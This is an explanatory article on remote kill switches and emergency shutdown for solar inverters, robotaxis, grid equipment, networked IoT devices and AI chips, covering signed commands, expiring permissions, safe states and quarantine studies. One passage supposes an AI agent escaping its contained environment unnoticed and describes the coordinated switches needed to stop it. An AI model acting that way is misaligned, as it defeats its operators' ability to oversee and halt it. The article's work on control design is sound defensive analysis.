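# Remote kill switches and emergency shutdown powers for networked AI and IoT devices

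## What a remote shutdown consists of

A remote kill switch is any mechanism by which someone at a distance can disconnect, disable or stop a networked device or computer system. The idea comes from industry. Kill switches are common on factory floors, where they halt a machine after an accident (The Indian Express, 2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. A factory's switch is usually on the same site as the machine and has the same owner, whereas a remote switch works over a network, often with a different company at each end. Most of the problems with remote switches come from these differences.

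People use the term "kill switch" loosely. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* applies it to "any technical means of preventing access to technology". In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says that for one building or data centre it could mean literally pulling a plug. At the global scale, the article adds, it might mean shutting down the internet. The phrase spread in 2026 because of AI, and US legislators want the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to order a company to shut down a model, as DW reports. But some household devices already have remote off switches, and the parts of a remote shutdown are easier to see in them.

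A home solar inverter turns direct current from rooftop panels into alternating current and sends it to the house or the grid. In *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, McCarthy, Marron and colleagues (2024) think that an intruder who took control of a single inverter would barely affect the grid today. But the intruder could harm the household by pushing the voltage or frequency outside safe limits and damaging appliances, or by cutting off its solar power during an outage. Compromising many inverters at once could have significant effects on the grid, more so as utilities come to depend on daytime solar. If a manufacturer uses the same software across product lines, a weakness in the home model may also let intruders into the larger commercial one.

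### Four things a switch can do

Whoever holds the switch could do four quite different things to that inverter:

- disconnect it from the data network, which ends the intruder's remote control but leaves the inverter running on whatever settings the intruder chose;
- disable one function, such as export to the grid, while the panels go on supplying the house;
- stop the inverter altogether;
- force it to restart and load other software.

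It is easy to choose the wrong shutdown method. Disconnecting an inverter from the network also prevents its operator from sending it further commands. Powering it off stops the harm temporarily, but the malicious software is still there when the power comes back. Installing clean software removes the intruder, who may soon return if the manufacturer has not fixed the vulnerability that let them in.

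The Australian state of Victoria requires most new rooftop solar systems to support two of the four actions, disabling export and stopping. Its "emergency backstop" has applied since October 2024 to new systems of up to 200 kVA (a measure of electrical capacity), with exemptions for some sites. Under the Victorian Government's *Requirements for Distributed Solar* (2025), software called the communications client must be able to turn generation down or de-energise the solar system on command from the local electricity distributor's server. The house keeps its grid supply. New South Wales is applying a backstop to new and upgraded inverter systems up to 200 kW, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026).

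Victoria built its backstop for sunny days of low demand, when exports from rooftop solar can push the grid outside safe limits and cause blackouts, rather than for hacked inverters. That affects almost every step below.

### From detection to restoration

Every shutdown needs the same chain: detect, decide, authorise, deliver, enforce, verify, restore. One broken link is enough to spoil it.

Detection is fairly easy in Victoria's case because the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system, can watch demand fall. A hacked inverter is harder to spot. The evidence is in its logs, which can show new user accounts, changed settings, failed logins and firmware updates from an unusual source. McCarthy and colleagues recommend storing those logs elsewhere so that an intruder on the device cannot tamper with them. They also tried their seven security guidelines, which include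 logging, on five commercially available inverters and found that only two could implement them all.

Then someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies a shutdown, and which kind. AEMO uses the backstop as a last resort, after measures such as directing generators or having power lines returned to service. The threshold for intrusions is harder to define in advance. One strange login hardly justifies switching off a household's solar system, but the same login on ten thousand inverters of one model might justify switching off all of them.

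A remote shutdown requires someone with the legal power to order it and a device that can tell a real order from a forged one. In Victoria, AEMO directs the distributor, and the distributor's server sends the command. But an inverter may also have accounts for the installer, the maintenance company, outside operators and the owner, so McCarthy and colleagues want each role to have only the permissions it needs. Attackers have reason to steal any account that can stop an inverter. The Indian Express reports the same worry about AI, that a built-in switch gives hackers another target.

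The shutdown command travels over the house's internet connection, by cable, Wi-Fi or SIM card, either directly or through a manufacturer's cloud service. A householder who changes the Wi-Fi password can unknowingly stop commands from reaching the device.

The hacked inverter and the sunny day differ most in how the shutdown is enforced. In the simplest Victorian arrangement, the communications client is inside the inverter, which works in a grid emergency, when nobody has tampered with the inverter. But an intruder with full control may control the software that should carry out the shutdown. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020), in *The Lazarus Effect*, warn of attackers who make devices refuse communication and updates from their administrator, or permanently damage the devices. Part of the remedy is physical. McCarthy and colleagues encourage manufacturers to design hardware that cannot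 enter an unsafe state whatever the software does, and suggest electro-mechanical protection such as over-voltage breakers.

After sending a shutdown command, the operator has to verify that the device has stopped. Victoria's rules require the client to be able to monitor readings at the site's grid connection and from each exporting device. These readings are weaker evidence when an intrusion is suspected, because in the simplest arrangement they travel through the inverter's own client. A distributor that doubts them would do better to check the electricity meter, which is a separate device.

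After a short loss of connection, an inverter returns to normal on its own when the connection is restored. After an intrusion, somebody has to restore trustworthy software and settings. McCarthy and colleagues recommend backing up the inverter's configuration for this purpose. However, the configuration file may include user credentials, so restoring it can also restore passwords that the intruder already knows.

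### How a device can check an order

Anyone who can reach the inverter could send it an order to stop exporting, so the distributor's server attaches a signature to its order. The server computes the signature from the message with a private key that only it holds. The inverter stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes locks inside AI chips with the public key hardwired into the circuit, so an attacker who took a chip apart would find no secret to steal.

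A signature proves who issued a message. It does not prove when. An attacker who recorded last month's genuine order to resume exporting could simply play it back. The usual defence is a nonce, a number used once: the device generates a fresh number, the server includes it in the signed reply, and the device rejects any reply that carries a different one. Petrie's chips would use random 128-bit numbers, and he puts the chance of one matching any previously approved licence at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. (The inputs he lists multiply out to about 3.6 trillion, so the odds are ten times better than he claims.)

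The server also needs to know which inverter it is talking to, and it uses a certificate to check. A certificate is a statement, signed by a body called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a named device for a stated period. If the device can no longer be trusted before that period ends, the authority adds its certificate to a revocation list, a signed list of certificates that should no longer be accepted.

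*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes an automated system for removing misbehaving devices from a network. A disconnected device can log in again a moment later, so the system's script revokes its certificate at the same time, without waiting for further confirmation. The server that handles network logins periodically fetches the updated list of revoked certificates. In lab tests, however, the login software read the list into memory only when it started, and reloading its configuration did not refresh that copy. A revoked certificate therefore kept working until a person or script fully restarted the software.

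The remaining tool is the watchdog timer, a circuit found in most small processors. It counts down and resets the device unless the software restarts the count in time. This restarts a device that has crashed, but an intruder's software can keep restarting the count and avoid the reset. An authenticated watchdog timer prevents this by accepting only fresh "tickets" signed by the administrator's server. Malicious software on the device cannot forge them, so the device will reset once the server stops issuing tickets and the count runs out. Huber and colleagues combine such a timer with a small protected recovery program that runs after the reset and can download clean software if the device holds none that the server has authorised. They built a working prototype on a cheap commercial microcontroller. The design assumes that an attacker can block communication only for a limited time and has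 no physical access to the device.

### Stop command and expiring permission

All of these tools use one of two basic designs. With a stop command, the device runs until it receives a valid order to stop. With an expiring permission, also called a dead-man's switch, the device stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. While everything works, the designs differ mainly in speed. A stop command takes effect on arrival, while an expiring permission can take until the end of its current term. If a failure keeps messages from reaching the device, a device that needs a stop command keeps running, while one with an expiring permission stops when the permission runs out.

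| What happens | Stop command | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary outage cuts the channel | The device keeps running | A healthy device stops once its permission expires |
| An attacker blocks the channel | The order never arrives and the device keeps running | The device stops once its permission expires |
| The keyholder loses every copy of the signing key | Nobody can stop the device | Nobody can keep the device running |
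| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop devices | The thief can keep devices running |

Petrie chooses the expiring design for AI chips because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Each of the thousands of small security circuits on his proposed chip would hold a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and rises with each valid licence. It falls by one with every authorised operation, so an idle chip does not use it up. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.

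A drawback of licensing is that the chip cannot distinguish an outage from a deliberate refusal to issue a licence. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning to deliver them by satellite link, or even on physical storage devices, if the network fails. Longer licences allow time for repairs, but they also let a stolen chip keep running for the same number of days.

Victoria's inverters combine the two designs. They accept direct commands to turn down or switch off, and they also work under export limits that can expire. If a limit expires without a replacement, or the inverter loses contact with the distributor's server, the client slowly lowers export to a preset failsafe level. Powercor's *Emergency backstop for minimum system load events*, a page by one of the state's distributors, gives that level as 0 kW until the customer reconnects the inverter. This is a much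 milder failure than Petrie's, because the inverter can still generate solar power for the household. It is the right response to surplus electricity on the grid, but it would not protect the household's appliances from an inverter with malicious settings, and it depends on the client still working as its maker intended.

### Levels, owners, and narrow or broad actions

The switches described so far sit in or near the device, but shutdowns can also happen elsewhere. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues published a scheme that sorts possible shutdowns of AI systems by three properties. The intervention level is the layer at which the shutdown happens, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level, who may well not be the technology's developer or owner. The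 intervention action can be narrow or broad. On the network, it could be temporarily blocking one internet address or severing connections between a great many. In the infrastructure, it could be disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

The scheme also fits the inverter fairly well. The householder can switch it off at the wall, the manufacturer may control it through a cloud account, the distributor may control it through the backstop, and the internet provider can cut the connection. Each has a different switch, and none automatically knows what the others have seen. Distance matters more for a device on somebody's wall than for an AI model in a data centre. Mondaq points out that switching off a local device requires access from another location and that the user has not modified the device to prevent the shutdown.

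Broad actions cause more collateral damage, and people sometimes take them only because nobody built a narrower option. In 2026, according to Mondaq, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled access for everyone.

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches. If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial AI model, the operator could restrict that customer's access, filter the internet address, or block the harness, meaning the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. If an AI agent has escaped its contained environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may take several broader switches at once, and coordination among their owners. The researchers want whoever issues an order to establish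 where the incident comes from, which mechanism or combination would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The right response to a compromised inverter could depend on how the intruder gained control. Stopping the inverter is enough if the intruder broke into only that one, but if the intruder holds a manufacturer's cloud account that controls fifty thousand inverters, the shutdown needs to target the account.

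## Choosing the state a device should stop in

For some devices, "off" is the most dangerous condition. A designer therefore has to pick a device's safe state before deciding how to put the device into it. The safe state is the condition in which the device does least harm once somebody has stopped or disconnected it.

| Device | If the power simply goes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature sensor | Readings end, with little harm unless someone takes the last one for a current one | Off, and shown as missing |
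| Lift | The brakes clamp, and passengers may be stuck between floors | At a floor with the doors open, then off |
| Traffic light | The junction goes dark and drivers have to sort it out themselves | Flashing red in every direction, on a backup battery |
| Moving car | The car loses control or halts wherever it is | Parked out of traffic, hazard lights on, doors free to open |
| Home solar inverter | The household loses its solar power, and the grid barely notices unless many stop together | Zero export while the house keeps its supply, or off if nobody can trust the settings |

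The safest state for a device to stop in depends on its job as well as its hardware. Switching off a smoke alarm is a bad idea, for example, even though it is only a sensor. Springs press a lift's brakes shut and electricity holds them open, so the brakes close in a power cut. This prevents the worst outcome, a falling car, but sometimes traps people. Inverters already switch themselves off when the grid around them goes dead, so that they don't electrify lines that a repair crew believes to be safe.

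### Three ways to stop a machine

Factories dealt with this question long before anyone connected an inverter to the internet. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power that drives the moving parts:

- category 0 removes the power immediately, and the machine coasts to rest or mechanical brakes halt it;
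- category 1 keeps the power on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then removes it;
- category 2 makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them after a risk assessment. Category 0, which cuts power immediately, has the advantage of depending on the fewest working parts. But a heavy flywheel without a brake can keep spinning long after the power is cut, even though its motor could have slowed it much sooner. And a crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load if the magnet loses power.

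The categories were written for machinery but fit networked devices fairly well. A lift that travels to the next floor, opens its doors and shuts down has made a category 1 stop. Victoria's inverters can cut their exports to zero and stay on, which is close to a category 2 stop.

A controlled stop, however, needs a working controller. If an intruder has rewritten the software that would bring the lift to the next floor, the only stop left is category 0, unless the device has a separate, protected "safe-mode" program. A designer therefore needs two safe states, one for when the device is working properly and one for when its software cannot be trusted. The lift's spring brakes are a tolerable fallback, but a car at speed has no comparable one.

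Wireless emergency stops can lose their signal. A worker who controls a crane from a handheld remote may walk behind a steel wall, or the remote's battery may run down, and the crane cannot distinguish either event from a broken stop button. The standard therefore requires wireless controls to stop the machine automatically if no valid signal arrives within a set time. This is an expiring permission with a very short term. It suits a factory, where an unnecessary stop interrupts production but does not leave the machine in the path of traffic moving at 80 km/h.

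### Cars that stopped in the road

Driverless cars are similarly programmed, in general, to stop and ask for remote help when they cannot determine what to do, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). Stopping is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, but it has gone badly when one problem affected a whole fleet.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had two such failures in San Francisco in 2022. On 18 May it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. On 28 June nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server, according to internal messages in a Wired report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. As many as 20 of them caused a traffic jam downtown, and some were stopped in crosswalks.

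A larger stall followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A screen in one car showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that some people waited nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors did open, but passengers in the middle lane would have had to step out into traffic.

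Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction". The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions and says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" response of stopping on the spot. That would fit the pattern, but Baidu hadn't published a cause when its cars reappeared in some outer districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技 also reports that a mandatory Chinese standard, whose drafters finished their text in June 2026, would require cars to handle lost communication or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems.

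Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco for a different reason, a backlog of requests to remote workers. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and put out traffic lights across it. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go. So many cars did this at once that some sat at junctions waiting for a reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks.

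In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives at least 63 manual retrievals, which is 4% of 1,593, so the two accounts agree. (The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is almost certainly the number of stops, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at a little over 800 cars.)

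The 96% figure supports leaving the power on, because a car that had shut down completely would have needed a person to fetch it. Even so, at least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the incident. How long a typical car blocked the road is unknown, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors.

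A battery-powered device that stops with its power on can also stay that way only until its battery runs out. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how around a dozen Waymo cars got stuck when Fourth of July crowds gridlocked San Francisco in 2026. Some ran out of battery and some needed towing.

These cars stopped in the road without anyone ordering them to. A remote stop command that triggered the same default would have the same result, and an attacker who stole the power to send it could do so at rush hour. Waymo's one deliberate order during the blackout was better. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in waves.

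A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars could not have received the remote help they seem to need. They could not have received the order to park either. A car therefore has to be able to reach a safe place using only its own sensors and stored map. It should finish the trip if the end is close, and otherwise go to a parking space or the roadside. It should stop in the lane only if it can't do any of these.

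### Wind and solar farms that kept running

The safest response for a power station that loses contact may be to keep running. On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The attack hit the substations where the farms connect to the grid, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams.

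The attackers got in through internet-facing remote-access equipment that did not require a second login factor. At most of the farms, they used a default account to load corrupted firmware onto the remote terminal units, which a distribution company uses to monitor and control a farm. The firmware made the units reboot endlessly. On another manufacturer's units, the attackers deleted all the files. They also reset the devices that link older equipment to the network, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses to slow repairs.

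The distribution companies lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

If those farms had run on an expiring permission, the attackers could have shut them down just by breaking the controllers. Instead, the farms kept generating electricity, but the operators could no longer monitor them, control them or reduce their output. That was bearable in late December, but continuing to generate could be the wrong default on the sunny days that Victoria's backstop is for.

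Running without contact is also only as safe as the equipment on site. In two cases the Polish attackers disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. The case for keeping a farm running is much weaker when it has lost both contact with its operator and this protection.

Attackers can get in through the remote-control channel itself. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second combined heat and power plant in December 2025, through a private APN, a closed part of a mobile network that companies use to reach their equipment.

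### Switching off many inverters at once

Thirty farms were too few to trouble the Polish grid, but home inverters exist in far greater numbers. A grid has to match supply to demand from one second to the next. When a lot of generation disappears, the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz and fast reserves step in to halt the fall. In continental Europe the EU's System Operation Guideline of 2017 sizes those reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, or 3 GW. The number of 5 kW home inverters that adds up to this is

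3,000,000 kW ÷ 5 kW = 600,000.

This assumes that every inverter is at full output. At half output it would take 1.2 million inverters, and at night switching off solar inverters removes nothing. The effect also depends on the kind of stop. If a house uses 1 kW of the 5 kW generated on its roof and exports the rest, disabling export removes 4 kW of supply from the grid. Stopping the inverter leaves the grid 5 kW short, because the house must also draw 1 kW from it.

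By this arithmetic, the fifty thousand inverters controlled through one stolen cloud account would total 250 MW, a twelfth of the reserve. An operator could probably stop them all at once without much trouble.

Using up the reserve doesn't automatically cause a blackout. When two French nuclear plants tripped simultaneously in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW, but its frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025). That is well above the level at which the grid starts cutting off customers to prevent a collapse. But after such a loss, the grid has little fast reserve left for another failure until slower power stations have taken over.

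The consultancy DNV wrote the study for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, and it estimates how much capacity a single company can reach. DNV took inverter shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023 and assumed that each manufacturer has remote access to 70% of what it sold. Huawei shipped 114 GW, so it could reach about 80 GW. Sungrow, with 54 GW, could reach about 38 GW, and SMA of Germany, with 30 GW, about 21 GW. On these figures Huawei would need less than 4% of its reachable inverters, all at full output, to remove 3 GW. (The study counts seven manufacturers above 10 GW and thirteen above 5 GW. Its own chart gives six and twelve.)

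These numbers are rough because shipments are not the same as working installations, the 70% is an assumption, and inverters across a continent never all reach full output together. DNV also assumes that anyone with remote access can start and stop the inverter, change its settings and replace its software. Even if the real figures were a quarter as large, the biggest manufacturers would still have remote access to several times as much capacity as the reserve.

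DNV's simulations suggest that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have significant consequences for the European grid. Outsiders can't check this because the public version of the report omits the detailed scenarios and results for security reasons. The 3 GW figure describes an attack, which can do more harm than switching devices off. For example, an attacker who made many inverters raise and lower the voltage together might trip the protective equipment of other power stations, though DNV says it is unclear how far existing voltage controls would counteract this.

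A manufacturer that discovered an intruder in its cloud might want to shut down all its devices immediately. If it could reach 80 GW of inverters running at half output, the shutdown would remove 40 GW of generation, about thirteen times the reserve, and do more damage than many intruders could.

Staggering the shutdown helps because fast reserves only have to cover the gap until other power stations can raise their output. Shutting down 600,000 inverters over an hour removes about 170 per second, or 50 MW per minute. The server can send the order in batches, for instance ten batches of 60,000 inverters, six minutes apart. Each batch is 300 MW, a tenth of the reserve, and the operator can watch the frequency and pause if something looks wrong. Alternatively, the server can send one order telling each inverter to shut down at a random moment within the hour. This needs only one successful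 transmission, but it is harder to halt midway.

Either way, each batch of inverters that stops together should be spread over a wide area. If a batch is all in one town, the same few power lines lose all 300 MW.

Staggering doesn't make the loss any smaller. If 40 GW has to be shut down, grid operators still have to replace 40 GW within the hour, and that much may not be available. Staggering also gives an intruder who sees the first batch shut down most of an hour to misuse the rest. It would be better to block the intruder's access to every inverter first, which need not remove any generation, and then stop the ones with suspect settings in batches. But this only works if an inverter keeps running when it loses contact with its server. Victoria's inverters lower their exports to the failsafe level instead, so cutting them all off would itself be a mass shutdown, though a gradual one.

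## Cutting a device off from the network

A device's internet connection runs through someone else's equipment, whose operator can block the device's traffic even if an intruder has rewritten the device's software. This is the main advantage of cutting the connection over sending the device an order to stop. But the device keeps running and may find another way online.

| Who makes the cut | What it can single out | Speed | Reach | What gets past it |
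|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the local access point | One device, if each has its own password or certificate | About a third of a second in one lab test | One home or site | A SIM card in the device, or a neighbour's Wi-Fi |
| Internet provider | Usually a whole household | Probably minutes, though infection reports may come only once a day | The provider's own customers | A mobile connection |
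| Mobile operator | One SIM, one handset, or everyone in an area | Probably minutes | Its own network, or several if operators share blocklists | A new SIM or a rewritten handset number |
| Satellite operator | One terminal, or every terminal in an area | Probably minutes, but registering the legitimate users takes much longer | Everywhere it offers service | A terminal registered in someone else's name |
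| Manufacturer, through its cloud accounts | One device, model or software version | The next time the device checks in | Worldwide | Malware that never uses the manufacturer's cloud |

### Removing one device from a local network

In most homes, every device uses the same Wi-Fi password. To lock out a hacked camera, the owner has to change that password and enter the new one on the television, the thermostat and every other device, which discourages people from locking the camera out. *Baseline Functionality for Security and Control of Commodity IoT Devices* (Miettinen, van Oorschot and Sadeghi, 2018) proposes a home gateway that gives each device its own password. The owner could then cancel the camera's password without touching the others.

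The gateway would look up each device's password by its MAC address, a hardware number that the device's network adapter sends when it connects. Software can change this address on many devices, so a camera blocked by a list of banned addresses can reconnect with a new one. A gateway that admits only approved addresses rejects the new address, and the camera can't get in by copying a printer's address unless it also has the printer's password.

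Companies can use certificates instead of passwords. Under a standard called 802.1X, an access point carries no ordinary traffic for a device until the device has proved its identity to a login server. The automated system in *Closing the Loop*, a paper from July 2026, builds on this standard and works with ordinary access points:

1. The device logs in with its own certificate. The login server checks the certificate and records the device's MAC address, a session number and the access point it is using.
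2. A monitoring program scores the device's traffic every minute. Three abnormal scores in a row raise an alarm.
3. The program sends the MAC address to the login server, which looks up the open session.
4. The login server tells the access point to end that session, and the access point confirms when it has done so.
5. The program also has the device's certificate revoked, which keeps the device out even if it changes its MAC address.

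The researchers tested this on a single Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, fitted with a motion sensor. They trained the detector on about six hours of normal traffic generated by a program on the Pi, then ran eight kinds of attack at three intensities. The detector caught all 24. In four timed trials, the Pi lost its connection an average of 336 milliseconds after the alarm, with a range of 319 to 372. The request to revoke its certificate took another 112 milliseconds. The researchers did not time the list download and server restart that must follow before a revocation takes effect, but the Pi failed to log back in after all four trials.

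Detecting an attack takes far longer than disconnecting the device. The alarm goes off only after three abnormal minutes in a row, so a two-minute attack, like the ones in the detection tests, ends before the device goes offline.

A bigger problem is that the system may cut off the victim of an attack. In these tests, a separate computer attacked the Pi, bounced traffic off it or impersonated it, and the system banned the Pi. In the timed trials, one packet per second was enough to trigger a ban. An attacker on the same network could probably get healthy devices banned one after another, and each would stay banned until an operator reinstated its certificate.

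False alarms would have the same effect. The detector wrongly flagged 4 of 137 normal minutes, or 2.92%. If such errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be

0.0292³ ≈ 0.000025, or about 1 in 40,000.

With 1,440 scores a day, a device would have a false alarm about once every 28 days, and a site with 1,000 devices would lose about 36 of them each day. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only four errors. Errors also probably cluster, since each score covers four minutes of traffic, and the real rate could well be higher. It would be safer to automate only the disconnection, which a healthy device can undo by logging in again, and to have a person approve each revocation.

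### Limiting what a device can reach

A less drastic option is to leave the device connected but restrict what it can contact. A thermostat needs to reach its manufacturer's server and perhaps a time server, but not a bank's website. RFC 8520, an internet standard from 2019, lets the manufacturer list the permitted destinations for each type of device in a file called a Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD). When the device connects, it gives the network a web address for its file. The network fetches the file, checks the manufacturer's signature and turns the list into rules that block everything else.

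A hacked thermostat could then keep heating the house but could not join an attack on a stranger's website. It would still be exposed to an intruder who had taken over the manufacturer's server, because the rules permit connections to it. The rules can also let through more than the manufacturer intended, because unrelated services at a large hosting company often share one IP address. A compromised device might also give the network the web address of another product's more permissive file, though putting the address in the device's certificate makes this harder.

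The main obstacle is that most manufacturers don't publish these files. Partly for this reason, *Closing the Loop* doesn't use them, even though its method can only remove a device from the network, not restrict it so finely.

Manufacturers that have gone out of business won't publish anything. In October 2016, days after the Mirai malware used hacked cameras and video recorders to knock major websites offline, engineers discussed abandoned devices on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). One complained that his smart television had received no updates for years and that its maker had stopped selling televisions in his country. In *Re: Spitballing IoT Security*, Brandon Butterworth (2016) replied that a kill switch was needed. He suggested giving devices a safety mark that somebody could revoke, like a web certificate.

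To earn the mark, a device would have to check in regularly at an internet address made up of its software version, model and manufacturer. The response would indicate whether the device was still allowed on the general internet. If not, the device would go offline and, if possible, notify its owner. Manufacturers would run the service for their own products, and a central body would take over if a manufacturer went out of business. Buyers would know from the start that the device could lose its connection if the manufacturer stopped keeping it safe.

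Butterworth admitted that the scheme had "tons of holes", such as an attacker turning the check off. Because the device itself has to run the check, the scheme works best for devices that are vulnerable but not yet hacked. He also suggested that internet providers could fake the answer locally to remove problem devices. But an attacker could fake it too, and switch off healthy devices. Signed answers would prevent this, but they would also stop providers from faking the answer. Revoking a software version would also ban every device that runs it, including devices that a firewall had protected from attack.

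The check-in traffic might have been more useful than the ban, because it would have let providers see what kinds of device their customers had. Providers usually lack this information, which limits what they can do about an infection.

### Quarantining a household

An internet provider that learns of an infected device generally knows which customer has it, but not whether it is the camera, the printer or the television, so it cuts off the whole household. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a European provider with several million customers that cut off homes with devices infected by Mirai.

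The provider received a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, and moved the matching customers into a "walled garden", where they could reach only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking, antivirus tools and a forum for elderly people. Any other page led to a notice about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could usually release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, and the provider released anyone still there after 30 days.

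From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email had no measurable effect, while quarantine had a statistically significant one (p = 0.036). Before the trial, the provider had quarantined another 97 customers and given them older, more technical instructions, and 88% of them were clean after two weeks.

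A quarantined device can look clean because it can't send anything. Çetin and colleagues therefore watched for another 21 days after the first 14 and counted a home as still infected if it reappeared. Since a quarantine lasted at most 30 days, this largely solves the problem.

The infection disappeared in 92% of the quarantined households, but also in 74% of the group that was not notified. About 30 of the 40 quarantined households would probably have lost the infection anyway, so quarantine cleaned up roughly seven more, and infections ended sooner. Mirai was stored only in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off and on removed it, but the device could quickly be reinfected. When the researchers reconnected seven devices in the lab, six were reinfected, in under 50 minutes on average. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group had another infection over the following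 five months, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for this.

Quarantine also harmed customers, who often couldn't identify the device responsible. In messages to the provider, 18 of those 97 customers and 4 of the 40 in the trial complained that they could not work. Some ran small businesses on a home subscription and said they had lost money. Roughly a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which doesn't help if the infected device is a camera. About half called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email. These calls cost the provider money, while most of the benefit of quarantine goes to strangers whom the device would have attacked, so providers have little incentive to quarantine anyone.

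Providers that rely on one list also miss most infections. A separate monitoring system detected around 150 infected addresses a day among the provider's home customers, while Shadowserver's list contained only about a tenth as many.

### Newer infections

These results are historical and concern malware that a restart could remove. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a second trial in the Netherlands in 2019, again with Mirai. The researchers meant to split 177 customers evenly, but a broken mail server left 59 in quarantine, 16 with only an email and 102 with no immediate notice. Among those who later answered a phone survey, 43 of the 50 notified customers were clean, compared with 23 of the 45 who had received no notice. Only 24% of notified customers followed all five recommended steps, but 92%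 followed at least one. The trial supports the earlier finding, though the 50 notified customers include 11 who received only an email.

Some later malware is much harder to remove. Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, followed 228 customers whose network storage devices had QSnatch, which survives a restart and blocks software updates. The manufacturer's cleaning instructions ran to 84 actions, and about 30% of the customers were still infected after six months. The provider had emailed them but not quarantined them, so we can't tell from the study whether quarantine would have worked better. It would at least have cut the malware off from its operators, but few households could put up with being limited to 41 websites for six months.

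Japan's national programme, NOTICE, relies on warnings. A government research institute looks for vulnerable or infected devices and internet providers tell the owners, according to *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022). The web service described in *Am I Infected?* (2025) lets people check their own connection without involving their provider. Both approaches avoid cutting off innocent members of a household, but neither stops an infected device if its owner does nothing.

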